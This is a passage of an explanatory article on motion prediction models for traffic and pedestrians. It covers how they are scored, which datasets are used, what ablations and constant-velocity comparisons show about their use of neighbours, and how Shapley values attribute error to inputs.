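# Which Input Cues Multi-Agent Motion Prediction Models Rely On

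## What motion prediction models are given and how they are scored

Motion prediction, also known as trajectory prediction or motion forecasting, is the task of estimating where pedestrians, vehicles or players will go in the next few seconds from their recent movements. Self-driving cars need it to plan around other traffic, and so do robots that move among people. Most current models are neural networks that take in the past movements of the agent in question and everyone around it, and often a map. But a network may not use every input it is given. Since 2019 researchers have been testing which inputs these models rely on, and several have found that the surrounding agents add little.

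Picture a street corner. A car slows towards a right turn, a pedestrian stands at the kerb of the crossing that the car would have to drive over, a second car follows, and a van stands parked across the road. The first car is the target agent, the one whose path the model has to predict. The pedestrian, the second car and the van are its neighbours, a word that covers every other agent in the input whether or not it matters to the target. The model receives the recent track of all four and returns a probability distribution over the target's future path, because the car might wait for the pedestrian, turn ahead of her, or carry straight on after all. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, write the task as learning

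$$P(X^i_{t+1:t+\Delta t} \mid X^{1:n}_{t-h:t})$$

where $i$ is the target, $n$ the number of agents, $h$ the length of the history and $\Delta t$ how far ahead the prediction reaches. All $n$ pasts stand to the right of the bar. Nothing in the formula forces a trained model to use more than one of them.

### The cues

A cue is one kind of input information. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the self-driving company Waymo, has about as full a set of cues as any. According to Waymo's *Motion* page, it records each agent's position, velocity, heading and dimensions ten times a second. The map includes lane centres and boundaries, crosswalks, speed bumps and stop signs. The dataset also gives each traffic signal's state at each moment and the lanes it controls. Later releases added laser scans and, in place of raw camera images, embeddings (lists of numbers that an image network computed from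 the images). A model receives 11 samples, covering one second of history and the current instant, and must predict the next 80 samples, or eight seconds.

Pedestrian data usually contains far less information. TrajNet++, a pedestrian benchmark described in *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi, 2020), supplies only ground coordinates, with no destinations or floor plan. Such data can't be used to study reliance on maps. It also omits glances and raised hands, which a human driver would look for at a corner.

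### Inside the model

Most models consist of an encoder, an interactor and a decoder. Makansi and colleagues described this structure for models from around 2020. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) examined newer driving models that still follow it.

A history encoder compresses each agent's past into a vector, $F^i$ for the target. An interaction encoder then takes the target's past together with the past of one neighbour $j$ and computes a vector $E^{ij}$ for the pair. It does this for every neighbour and merges the results, in the simplest case by averaging:

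$$\bar{E}^i = \frac{1}{|N_i|} \sum_{j \in N_i} E^{ij}$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of agents that the model treats as neighbours of the target, such as those close enough to it, and $|N_i|$ is their number. Finally, a decoder turns $F^i$ and $\bar{E}^i$ into future paths.

In this design, the target's own past has a separate channel, while all the neighbours share one, so training can produce a decoder that relies almost entirely on $F^i$. An experimenter can also remove a neighbour from a trained model's input by deleting it from $N_i$, without retraining.

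Designs differ most in the merging step, because the number of neighbours changes from scene to scene. Social LSTM (2016) lays a grid around the target and fills each cell with a summary of the past of whoever is there. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory, computes the summary. Graph models treat agents as nodes and pass information along the edges between them, often with a learned weight on each edge. Transformers compute attention weights, which set how much each agent's vector draws on each of the others. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds on QCNet, a transformer encoder that applies attention across an agent's own time steps, then from agents to map elements, then among agents, and runs through that cycle twice. These families overlap. Kothari and colleagues show that graph networks with attention are a special case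 of the same pipeline.

### One agent at a time, or several together

Marginal prediction gives each target its own list of futures, while joint prediction gives a list of futures that each cover several agents at once. For example, in one joint future the car waits and the pedestrian crosses, and in another the car turns and the pedestrian stays put. Waymo runs a benchmark for each type. According to *MotionLM* (2023), the marginal benchmark requires six paths per target, and the joint benchmark, called interactive, requires six weighted joint futures for two agents that the dataset marks as interacting.

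Marginal models predict each agent's future separately, but they can still account for interaction. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the Waymo dataset, notes that these models take the other agents into account as input. However, they can't keep their outputs consistent with each other. Combining six futures per agent gives 36 candidate scenes for two agents and about 1.7 million for eight, many of them with collisions, so Zhou and colleagues predict joint futures directly.

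Ettinger and colleagues trained a basic network in two versions, a marginal one that predicts each agent's future separately and a joint one that predicts the agents' futures together. On interacting pairs of vehicles, the average error over eight seconds was 4.16 m for the marginal version and 3.81 m for the joint version. But only the joint version received the other agent's features, so the gain may come from the extra cue as much as from the joint output.

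### Scores

Suppose that the car at the corner in fact waits, and that a model offered three futures with one point per second. The distances from the true path, in metres, might be:

| Predicted future | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Average | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turns ahead of the pedestrian | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Waits, but stops too early | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
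| Brakes late, then waits | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

minADE, the minimum average displacement error, is the lowest number in the "Average" column, 1.0 m. minFDE, the minimum final displacement error, is the lowest in the "Final" column, 0.6 m, and here it belongs to a different future. Neither score depends on how probable the model made each option. It could have put 90% on turning ahead of the pedestrian and scored exactly the same. Extra guesses can only help, too: Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE kept improving as they allowed more predictions, so two minADE figures are comparable only if both models had the same number of tries.

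Miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the predicted futures comes close enough to the true one, and the threshold for this varies. *A Trajectory Generator for High-Density Traffic and Diverse Agent-Interaction Scenarios* (2025) uses a fixed threshold of 2.0 m at the endpoint. The rules for Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* challenge allow errors of 1 m sideways and 2 m lengthwise after three seconds, rising to 3 m sideways and 6 m lengthwise after eight. They halve these limits for agents that start out slower than 1.4 m/s.

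The negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes the whole predicted distribution into account. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened, so lower is better. If we treat waiting as a single outcome and the agent does wait, a model that assigned it 90% scores 0.1, and one that assigned it 10% scores 2.3. Real models assign probability densities to positions instead, and a density can exceed 1, so published NLL values are sometimes negative.

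Joint prediction metrics take the minimum error over whole scenes. Suppose one predicted scene is off by 0.5 m for the car and 3 m for the pedestrian, and another is off by 3 m for the car and 0.5 m for the pedestrian. Marginal scoring uses the better path for each agent, so the average error is 0.5 m. Joint scoring averages the two errors within each scene, which gives 1.75 m for either one.

### The datasets

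Most of the evidence on which cues models rely on comes from a few datasets. The figures for the first four datasets below are from Makansi and colleagues, and those for the last are from Waymo and from Ettinger and colleagues.

| Dataset | What moves in it | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETH-UCY | Pedestrians in five scenes | 1,536 pedestrians |
| Stanford Drone | Pedestrians, cyclists, skaters and cars on a campus | 20 scenes, over 11,000 agents |
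| nuScenes | City traffic in Boston and Singapore | Over 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds |
| SportVU | Ten professional basketball players and the ball | 7,000 training and 100 test scenes, selected from several seasons |
| Waymo Open Motion | Vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in six US cities | 103,354 segments of 20 seconds |

How much interaction do they contain? There is no common yardstick, and each of the available ones measures something slightly different.

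Kothari and colleagues categorised scenes from ETH-UCY, using a sample that favoured interaction. Even so, at one of the ETH locations they class only 639 of 1,137 scenes as interacting, and in 226 a Kalman filter, a standard extrapolation method, predicts the endpoint to within half a metre. They label a scene as interacting if a neighbour is less than 5 m away and roughly straight ahead, whether or not anyone changed course.

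In *Mode Collapse Happens*, Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) searched nuScenes for pairs of vehicles that start on different paths and come to share one within six seconds of each other, as in merging or crossing. They found 351 such pairs among 16,756, or 2.1%. This count covers critical encounters but underestimates interaction overall, because it excludes cars following one another in a lane, where one driver's braking affects the next.

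Waymo searched a much larger body of recordings for interactions such as merges and unprotected turns, and set aside an interactive test split. To check this split, Ettinger and colleagues measured how much a model's prediction for one agent shifts when the model also receives the other agent's true future. The shift exceeded their lower threshold in 73% of pairs in the interactive split, compared with 48% in the standard split. This is decent evidence that the interactive split contains more interaction, but the percentages depend on the model that produced the predictions, so they aren't an absolute measure.

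Makansi and colleagues included the basketball dataset SportVU because they wanted a setting where interaction should clearly matter, and defenders spend the game reacting to other players. They judge ETH-UCY, Stanford Drone and nuScenes poorly suited to testing whether models learn interaction. But they base this judgment largely on how models behaved on those datasets, so it isn't independent proof that the datasets lack interactions.

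### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a researcher deletes the pedestrian from the corner scene and neighbours from thousands of other scenes, and the average error doesn't change. The claim that the model doesn't use neighbours could then mean any of three things.

It could mean that the output ignores the cue, so the model predicts the same paths with and without the pedestrian. Anyone can check this by running the model twice, even if they don't know what the car did next.

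It could mean that the cue changes the output without improving accuracy. The pedestrian's presence may shift the predicted path closer to the true path in some scenes and further from it in others, so that the effects on error cancel out over the dataset. A researcher who looks only at average error can't tell this model from one whose predictions don't depend on neighbours, although the two would behave very differently on the road.

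It could also be a claim about the data, that the neighbours' pasts carry no information about the target's future beyond what the other inputs already hold, so even a perfect model would gain nothing from them. No test on a single model can establish that. Makansi and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own method, a near-zero score for a neighbour may only mean that the model never learned to pick up its influence. The score is evidence of a model failure only when the influence is already known to exist. Nor does a strong reaction to a cue show that the cue carries information, since the model can learn a coincidence in the training data.

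Finding that a neighbour adds no information also doesn't show that it has no influence. The car at the corner may be braking because of the pedestrian, but by the time the model makes its prediction, the braking is in the car's own track, so the pedestrian is redundant as an input. Something like this seems to happen in nuScenes. Hugenholtz and colleagues tested predictions of which vehicle would go first in the 41 critical pairs in its validation set. Extrapolating each vehicle at its current speed and heading was correct from the earliest frame onwards in 78% of pairs, compared with 56% for AgentFormer, a transformer that predicts all agents jointly. The sample is small, and only six pairs offered a full six seconds of warning, but the result suggests that drivers have often settled who goes first, and show it in their speed, before the prediction begins.

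Reliance can mean a change in a model's output or in its accuracy, and a study's conclusion depends on which it measured.

### What an average hides

When errors are averaged over all scenes, a model that ignores neighbours can rank above one that handles them well. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scenes are interactive. Model A ignores neighbours, and its error is 0.50 m in the 950 ordinary scenes and 2.00 m in the interactive ones, which averages to 0.575 m. Model B is identical except that it handles neighbours well, which halves its error in the interactive scenes to 1.00 m but lowers its average by only 0.05 m, to 0.525 m. Model C ignores neighbours and has the same 2.00 m error as A in the interactive scenes, but it extrapolates a little better, with an error of 0.44 m in the ordinary ones. Its average is 0.518 m, which is lower than B's.

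Rare scenes also have little effect on training when a network is trained to minimise average error. *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments* (2023), a systematic review, warns that a large share of non-interactive paths can keep a model from learning interaction at all. Kothari and colleagues found some evidence for this when they penalised errors only on the main pedestrian in each scene and not on the surrounding pedestrians, many of whom stand still or walk straight. Predicted collisions on real data fell from 7.4% to 5.4%.

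Restricting the test to interactive scenes helps, but models with similar distance errors can still differ in how often they predict collisions. On the interacting scenes of TrajNet++, a model that merges neighbours by taking the maximum of their features had an average error of 0.57 m and predicted a collision in 12.6% of scenes. A model that uses a grid of relative velocities had an average error of 0.56 m but predicted a collision in only 5.4%.

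Some researchers instead split their results by type of motion. *Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information in Human Motion* (2026) reports steady walking, turning, speeding up and slowing down separately, so that steady walking, which is easy to predict, doesn't dominate the results. It gives the median error for each type because a few very large errors would distort the mean. However, the median makes it harder to tell whether a model uses information about neighbours. If only one scene in twenty depends on a neighbour, the median will barely change however badly the model predicts those scenes.

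## Comparing models trained with and without each cue

The most direct way to measure how much a cue helps is to train a network with and without it and compare the errors. Researchers call this an ablation. For some years ablations were the main evidence that pedestrian models learn interaction. A network with a social module, the part that processes neighbours, had a lower error than one without, and its designers attributed the improvement to information about neighbours. That explanation became harder to believe when Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, beat leading networks with a formula that uses no information about neighbours.

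### The constant velocity model

The formula takes a pedestrian's last two positions and repeats the step between them:

$$\hat{p}^{\,t+k} = p^t + k\,(p^t - p^{t-1}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 12$$

Here $p^t$ is the current position and $k$ counts time steps of 0.4 seconds. The formula requires no training. It would predict that the car at the corner continues straight at its current speed, whatever the pedestrian did.

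Schöller and colleagues tested it on ETH-UCY under the usual protocol. A model takes eight observed positions (3.2 seconds) and predicts the next twelve (4.8 seconds). Each network is trained on four of the five scenes and tested on the fifth. The table gives the average and final displacement errors (ADE and FDE) in metres. For models that make 20 guesses, these are the errors of the best guess.

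| Model | Receives neighbours | Guesses | ADE | FDE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant velocity | No | 1 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| RED | No | 1 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| SR-LSTM | Yes | 1 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Linear regression | No | 1 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Constant velocity, sampled | No | 20 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Social GAN, version tested | No | 20 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| SoPhie | Yes | 20 | 0.54 | 1.15 |

RED is a recurrent encoder with a small feed-forward network on top. SR-LSTM passes messages between pedestrians, and Social GAN and SoPhie are generative networks that produce a different path each time they run. For comparison with these generative networks, the sampled version of constant velocity turns the predicted direction by a random angle with a standard deviation of 25°, so repeated samples give straight paths in different directions.

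The 5 cm gap between RED and constant velocity is the most reliable of these results, because Schöller and colleagues rebuilt and trained RED themselves, whereas they copied the figures for SR-LSTM and SoPhie from the original papers. They ran Social GAN without interaction pooling, because its developers had found that this version scored better. Its worse average result than the fan of straight lines therefore can't show that a model failed to benefit from information about neighbours, though the better score without pooling suggests that the information didn't help. Social GAN did better than the fan in three of the five scenes but much worse in the other two, especially Hotel, where its ADE was 0.38 m against 0.19 m.

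### Learned scene layouts

Hotel also shows one way a network can be less accurate than a straight-line prediction. Most people in that scene walk up and down the image, while in the other four scenes most walk across it. A simple feed-forward network that received absolute positions learned the sideways pattern in training and had an ADE of 1.59 m on Hotel.

Schöller and colleagues then gave it only the movement from each position to the next, so that it couldn't associate particular coordinates with particular habits. The error fell to 0.45 m. When they also rotated the training paths by random angles, which removes any preferred direction, it fell to 0.30 m. Averaged over all five scenes, the two changes lowered the network's ADE from 0.74 m to 0.42 m, and RED's from 0.79 m to 0.41 m. (The paper prints identical Hotel ADEs for both networks but different FDEs, which looks like a copying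 error, so the Hotel figures for RED are best left aside.)

An effect of this size can easily hide the one an ablation is meant to measure. In *Social Attention* (2017), a plain LSTM did badly compared with models that received information about neighbours, and the paper attributed the gap to that missing information. Schöller and colleagues suspect the gap came from the coordinates, since the LSTM was trained on absolute positions without any rotations. They didn't rerun the experiment, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

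### Shorter histories

Keeping relative motion and rotations, Schöller and colleagues retrained both networks on progressively shorter histories. The feed-forward network's ADE was 0.42 m with all seven past steps and 0.41 m with only the latest one. RED's was 0.41 m and 0.40 m, respectively. Intermediate lengths made no real difference either. Successive steps in this data have correlations between 0.91 and 1.0, so the older ones add little information.

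A network trained on seven steps doesn't necessarily use only the last. Schöller and colleagues also measured how much the predicted path shifts when each past step changes slightly. This measures the effect on the output rather than on accuracy, and only for tiny changes, unlike the integrated gradients used in later studies. The latest step accounted for 68.2% of the total sensitivity in the feed-forward network and 80.3% in RED. Older steps therefore accounted for nearly a third of the feed-forward network's sensitivity, even though a network that never received them did just as well.

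Retraining a model without a cue can show whether the cue adds usable information for a particular architecture, dataset and training method. It can't show whether an already trained model uses the cue, because a network trained without it can learn to get the same information from other inputs. Testing that requires changing the trained model's input while keeping its weights fixed, as later studies did with neighbours.

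*Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) cut the history given to trained models to one or two time steps without retraining them. Trajectron++, a recurrent graph model that receives velocities as well as positions, was less than 1 cm worse. But with one time step, the ADE rose to 1.94 m for AgentFormer and to 3.76 m for Y-Net, which draws past positions onto a map. Both work from positions, and speed can't be calculated from a single position. Adding a second time step removed most of the extra error. These two models therefore depend on having at least two positions, but part of the error may also come from how the study filled the missing steps. It used placeholder values or repeated positions, which were not part of the models' training.

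### Neighbours' pasts and neighbours' futures

For neighbours, Schöller and colleagues trained three versions of each network. One received no neighbours, one received the pasts of the 12 nearest, and one received those neighbours' true future positions, which no real predictor could know. The ADEs in metres were:

| Network | No neighbours | Neighbours' pasts | Neighbours' true futures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
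| Feed-forward | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| RED | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The last column is surprising because knowing exactly where other people will be should help predict a pedestrian's path if the pedestrian steers around them. In one scene, the feed-forward network predicted a path straight into a group of people standing still, even though its input included their future positions. Schöller and colleagues conclude that interactions are either unpredictable or too minor, on average, to affect the error much.

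A third possibility is that these networks were bad at using the information. Extra input can't hurt an ideal learner, because it could always ignore it. The increase in error from 0.42 m to 0.47 m is therefore partly a failure of training. The neighbours' pasts add 192 numbers to the 14 that describe the target's own movement, and the feed-forward network has to process them in hidden layers of 60 and 30 units, without pooling or attention. The increase also suggests that the network did use the neighbours' pasts, but badly. This is the case described earlier in which a cue changes the output without improving accuracy.

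Boucaud, Aloise and Saunier (2021), in *Soft Attention*, rebuilt three models that weight neighbours by attention (VAIN, Social-Ways and Social-BiGAT) and trained each one twice on ETH-UCY, once with the real neighbours and once with a random number of random paths in their place. This is a cleaner design than deleting the social module, because the network keeps the same size and structure.

They also ran a second experiment. Starting from the normally trained models, they multiplied the output of the social module by an adjustable gate, did the same for the module that encodes the target's own past, and continued training with a small penalty for each open gate. The gate on the social module closed completely, and the gate on the target's past stayed fully open. The resulting ADEs in metres, averaged over five runs, were:

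| Model | Real neighbours | Random paths | After gating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social-BiGAT | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Social-Ways | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| VAIN | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

A constant-velocity model scored 0.56 m on the same data. The gated models had trained for longer, so their improvement doesn't prove that neighbour information hurts predictions. A gate also closes whenever its module's benefit is smaller than the penalty, so the social module may have helped slightly. Even so, the two experiments together are strong evidence that these three models gained nothing useful from neighbours on this dataset.

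Boucaud and colleagues go further and say that the models ignore neighbours, but the results with random paths don't show this. A model that ignored its neighbours should score the same with real ones as with noise, but the normally trained models scored 1 to 4 cm worse. If that difference is real, these models were probably learning something from the neighbours that didn't carry over to the test scene.

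### Studies that report gains

Other ablations do find that neighbours help, and the one with the largest gain that is easy to interpret dates from June 2026. Delécluse, Wannous and colleagues (2026), in *Three-Step Hierarchical Transformer for Multi-Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*, built a model in three stages. The first extends each pedestrian's path into the future, the second adjusts it for body pose, and the third applies attention across all the pedestrians' predicted paths. They ran the ablation on JTA, a synthetic dataset of dense crowds:

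| Input | Target alone, ADE | All pedestrians, ADE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paths only | 1.35 m | 1.02 m |
| Paths and body pose | 1.30 m | 0.96 m |

Including neighbours cut the error by about a quarter, while including pose cut it by only 4 to 6%. The models may differ in more than their input, though. Delécluse and colleagues trained them all with the same protocol but don't report whether they matched the number of parameters. A model that handles one pedestrian has no neighbours to attend to in the third stage, so it may have less usable capacity. Replacing the neighbours with random paths, as Boucaud and colleagues did, would have settled whether capacity contributed to the difference. Still, capacity alone seems unlikely to explain a difference of a third of a metre.

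A bigger worry is that software moves the pedestrians in JTA, and its rules may be easier to learn than the habits of real people. Delécluse and colleagues also tested their model on two real datasets but don't report this ablation for them. Their retrained baselines give a rough idea of what the result might have been. Social LSTM, which pools information from neighbours, had a lower ADE than a plain transformer that treats each pedestrian alone, by 35 cm on JTA, 9 cm on the robot-recorded dataset JRDB and 2 cm on a dataset of urban road traffic. The gap is much smaller on the real datasets, though it doesn't isolate the effect of neighbours because the two baselines also differ in architecture.

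On real data the gains are usually a few per cent. *SocialCircle* (2023) divides the target's surroundings into eight angular sectors and summarises the speed, distance and direction of the neighbours in each. Adding this summary to a plain transformer reduced its ADE on Stanford Drone from 17.44 to 16.47 pixels, or by 5.6%. Both versions used the same learning rate, batch size and number of training rounds, but five of the six training runs of the plain transformer broke down before the end, compared with two of six with the summary. The paper suggests that the module may stabilise training, so some of the 5.6% may come from that rather than from information about neighbours. In its tests on three stronger models, *SocialCircle* replaced an existing social module with the new one, so those tests compare two ways of representing neighbours and don't measure how much information about neighbours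 helps.

*SocialCVAE* (2024) reports a far larger gain. Giving a model's random component a map of likely collisions cut its ADE on Stanford Drone from 8.64 to 1.48 pixels. These figures aren't comparable with those of ordinary ablations because of how *SocialCVAE* scores predictions. It samples 20 points at every time step and keeps the best one each time, instead of keeping the best of 20 complete paths, so the selection uses the true future twelve times. As a result, the final error, 1.06 pixels, is smaller than the average error, although errors normally grow with time.

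An ablation based only on displacement error can also miss an improvement in how a model handles neighbours. *Social NCE* (2020) added a training objective meant to make two models more aware of other people, without changing their inputs. Predicted collisions fell by 37.0% for Social-STGCNN and by 45.7% for Trajectron++, while the final displacement error stayed about the same.

### Constant velocity against newer models

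Whether constant velocity, which predicts a straight line, is as accurate as neural networks depends mostly on how many guesses the networks get. Uhlemann and colleagues compared it with five networks from 2018 to 2022 on ETH-UCY. With 20 guesses, the networks were much more accurate, and AgentFormer reached an ADE of 0.23 m against 0.52 m for constant velocity. With one guess each, none of them beat constant velocity, and the closest was Trajectron++ at 0.555 m. Much of the difference had little to do with interaction. It came from people standing still, because the networks tended to predict that they would walk off, while constant velocity leaves them where they are.

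*TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to more recent models. On ETH-UCY, it reports errors of 0.52 m for constant velocity, 0.47 m for its sampled version and 0.20 m for MoFlow, a generative network from 2025. Constant velocity is therefore no longer competitive when models are allowed 20 guesses. These scores don't show whether MoFlow's single most likely path would also beat constant velocity.

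The results were different when the networks were tested on Stanford Drone without retraining. After training on one of the ETH-UCY splits, EigenTrajectory had an average error of 14.5 pixels and MoFlow 17.3, compared with 16.3 for sampled constant velocity. MoFlow still had a lower final error than constant velocity, at 27.6 pixels against 31.8. Part of the networks' advantage on ETH-UCY evidently doesn't transfer to new places, as one would expect if they had learned layouts and local habits along with how people walk.

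Both studies report an ADE of 0.52 m for constant velocity on ETH-UCY, well above the 0.39 m that Schöller and colleagues reported in 2019. Schöller and colleagues included tracks with as few as two future positions, which are easier to predict than a full twelve. They also reported 0.58 m on the ETH scene, while Zhao and colleagues reported 1.01 m, so the two groups must have prepared that scene differently. ADEs from different papers therefore can't safely be compared, and the 2019 comparison with SR-LSTM is open to this objection because it used a number copied from another paper.

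*Seeing Beyond the Next Step* (November 2026) reports that its new model's single-path errors on the ETH scene are 1.05 m on average and 2.08 m at the end. Zhao and colleagues report 1.01 m and 2.24 m for constant velocity on the same scene. If the data preparation matches, seven years of work have brought little improvement in single-path prediction on this scene. Some applications need more than one path, however. *PRISA* (2026), a system that assesses collision risk at road intersections, includes constant velocity as a reference but can't use it for the assessment, because its risk measure needs a distribution over paths and constant velocity gives only one.

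In city traffic the straight line does lose, even with one guess. Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Snapshot*, tested pedestrian prediction on Argoverse 2, a driving dataset with maps. On its original validation set, constant velocity had an ADE of 0.719 m, QCNet 0.654 m and their own small network, also called Snapshot, 0.605 m. They then built a larger benchmark from the same recordings, with about 127,000 test tracks, and ran ablations on it:

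| Model and input | ADE |
| --- | --- |
| Constant velocity | 0.793 m |
| Snapshot without the map | 0.647 m |
| Snapshot without neighbours | 0.583 m |
| Snapshot with the nearest neighbours | 0.565 m |
| Snapshot with the neighbours most likely to collide | 0.548 m |

Snapshot with the nearest neighbours has an error about 23 cm lower than a straight-line prediction. Removing the map raises the error by 8 cm, while removing the neighbours raises it by less than 2 cm. But the network takes at most seven neighbours, and choosing them by collision risk, calculated from everyone's current velocity, instead of by distance lowered the error by almost as much again as including neighbours did.

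## How Shapley values divide a model's accuracy among its inputs

The simplest way to test whether a trained network uses the target's neighbours is to delete them one at a time and record the change in error, but this test fails when two neighbours carry the same information. Suppose two cars ahead of the target brake for the same obstacle. The error is 1.5 m with both cars in the input, 1.5 m with either one alone, and 2.0 m with neither. Deleting just one car leaves the error unchanged, so each appears to contribute nothing, even though together they reduce the error by 0.5 m.

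Shapley values deal with this by adding each input to every combination of the others and averaging the effects. Here each car would get credit for 0.25 m. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Makansi and colleagues adapted it to motion prediction. In their version, the players are the target's past and the neighbours, and the quantity to divide is the model's error.

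### The formula

Let $N$ be the set of $n$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the result of running the model with only the inputs in the subset $S$. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over every subset $S$ that lacks $i$, including the empty one. The term in the large brackets is the change in the result when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction weights this change, and $|S|$ is the number of inputs in $S$.

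If the inputs arrive one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are present when $i$ arrives. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) explains that the members of $S$ can arrive before $i$ in $|S|!$ orders, and the remaining inputs can arrive after it in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders. Multiplying these counts and dividing by $n!$, the number of possible orders of all the inputs, gives the probability. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that an input makes when it arrives.

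The values of all the inputs add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the model's result with all the inputs and its result with none. An input that never changes the result gets zero, and two inputs with identical effects get the same value. The values are also additive, so an input's value for the average error over many scenes is the average of its values in the individual scenes. Only Shapley values have all these properties, which is the usual argument for using them. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that this uniqueness means little in practice, because researchers define $v$ in different ways and get very different values.

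### What to divide, and what replaces a missing input

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) analysed 26 methods that explain a model by removing inputs. The methods differ in how they remove an input, which behaviour of the model they examine and how they summarise the effects. Choosing Shapley values determines only how the effects are summarised, so researchers must still choose how to remove inputs and which behaviour to examine.

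Shapley values can divide up a model's output, its uncertainty or its error. When researchers divide up the output, a pedestrian who makes the model predict that the car at the corner will stop gets a large value even if the car drove on. Dividing up uncertainty gives credit to any input that makes the model more confident, even when the prediction is wrong. Only dividing up the error shows which neighbours help the prediction and which harm it, but this requires the true future, so it works only on recorded data. Makansi and colleagues chose the error, so their values measure reliance as a change in accuracy. They used the NLL for models that output a probability distribution, and minADE for PECNet, a pedestrian model that outputs only sample paths. With minADE, a neighbour gets credit only for improving the best of those paths.

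Researchers disagree more about how to remove an input. One option is to replace it with values from recorded examples that match the remaining inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can give credit to an input that the model never uses. In their example, a model computes $y^2$ and ignores a second input, $x$. In the data, $x = 5$ occurs only with $y = 5$, so knowing $x$ reveals $y$, and the two inputs get equal values of about 11. The same could happen when the target pedestrian walks beside a friend. If the experimenter hid the target's past, the matching examples would supply a past much like the friend's, and the error would fall. The friend would get credit even in a model that ignores neighbours.

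Covert and colleagues nevertheless favour matching examples, because they consider this the only method consistent with the rules of probability. Makansi and colleagues cite the opposite view, that removing an input is an intervention, so the remaining inputs shouldn't determine what replaces it. Replacements drawn without regard to the other inputs suit a study of reliance better, because they show how the model uses an input, whereas matching examples show how much information the input carries about the result.

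Makansi and colleagues didn't use random replacements for their main results, because a random neighbour still gives the model something to react to and because averaging over many replacements takes a lot of computation. They replaced the target's past with a motionless one and deleted neighbours altogether. In the model's interaction graph, an entry $A^{ij}$ is 1 if the model treats agent $j$ as a neighbour of target $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. To delete the neighbour, they cut this edge:

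$$A^{ij} = 0 \quad \text{if } j \notin S$$

Agent $j$ then drops out of the model's average over neighbours, and no placeholder remains.

Replacing the target's past with a motionless one is less clean, because it gives the model false information that a walking person is standing still. The Shapley value of the target's past therefore measures how much better the model predicts with the real past than with this misleading one. For the same quality of prediction, the value will tend to be larger for fast targets than for slow ones.

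### A worked example

Suppose a scene's inputs are the target's past, P, and two neighbours, A and B. The model's error with each combination is as follows.

| Inputs present | Error without P | Error with P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No neighbours | 6.0 m | 2.0 m |
| A | 6.0 m | 1.6 m |
| B | 6.0 m | 2.3 m |
| A and B | 6.0 m | 1.9 m |

Without P, the model predicts that the target will stay where it is, so the neighbours make no difference. With three inputs, the formula gives a weight of 1/3 to the empty subset, 1/6 to each subset of one and 1/3 to the subset of two. For neighbour A, taking the subsets in the order empty, B, P, and P with B:

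$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(6.0-6.0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(6.0-6.0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1.6-2.0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1.9-2.3) = -0.20$$

Listing all six orders in which the three inputs can be added gives the same answer, along with the Shapley values of the other two inputs. Each entry is the change in error, in metres, from adding that input.

| Order of arrival | P | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P, A, B | −4.0 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
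| P, B, A | −4.0 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| A, P, B | −4.4 | 0 | +0.3 |
| B, P, A | −3.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| A, B, P | −4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, P | −4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **−4.05** | **−0.20** | **+0.15** |

The averages add up to −4.1 m, which is the full model's error of 1.9 m minus its 6.0 m error with no inputs. A negative value means the input lowers the error, so A makes the model more accurate and B makes it less accurate.

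Removing both neighbours at once raises the error only from 1.9 m to 2.0 m because their effects nearly cancel. Whenever the target's past is present, A lowers the error by 0.4 m and B raises it by 0.3 m.

The Shapley values of A and B are half as large as these effects because each neighbour comes before P in half of the orders, when it can't change anything. If the experimenter always kept the target's past and treated only the neighbours as players, the values would be −0.40 m and +0.30 m. Jost and colleagues keep the targets' paths in place in their test of joint prediction. Values from the two designs aren't directly comparable. Including the target's past as a player makes neighbours look less important beside it, but can't reduce a real effect to zero.

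### The social interaction score

Averaging the value of the target's past over a dataset is straightforward because every scene has one. Neighbours come and go, and there is no "neighbour A" common to all scenes. Makansi and colleagues therefore take the most helpful neighbour in each scene and average its value over the scenes. They call the result the social interaction score. With negative values for helpful neighbours, as above, it is

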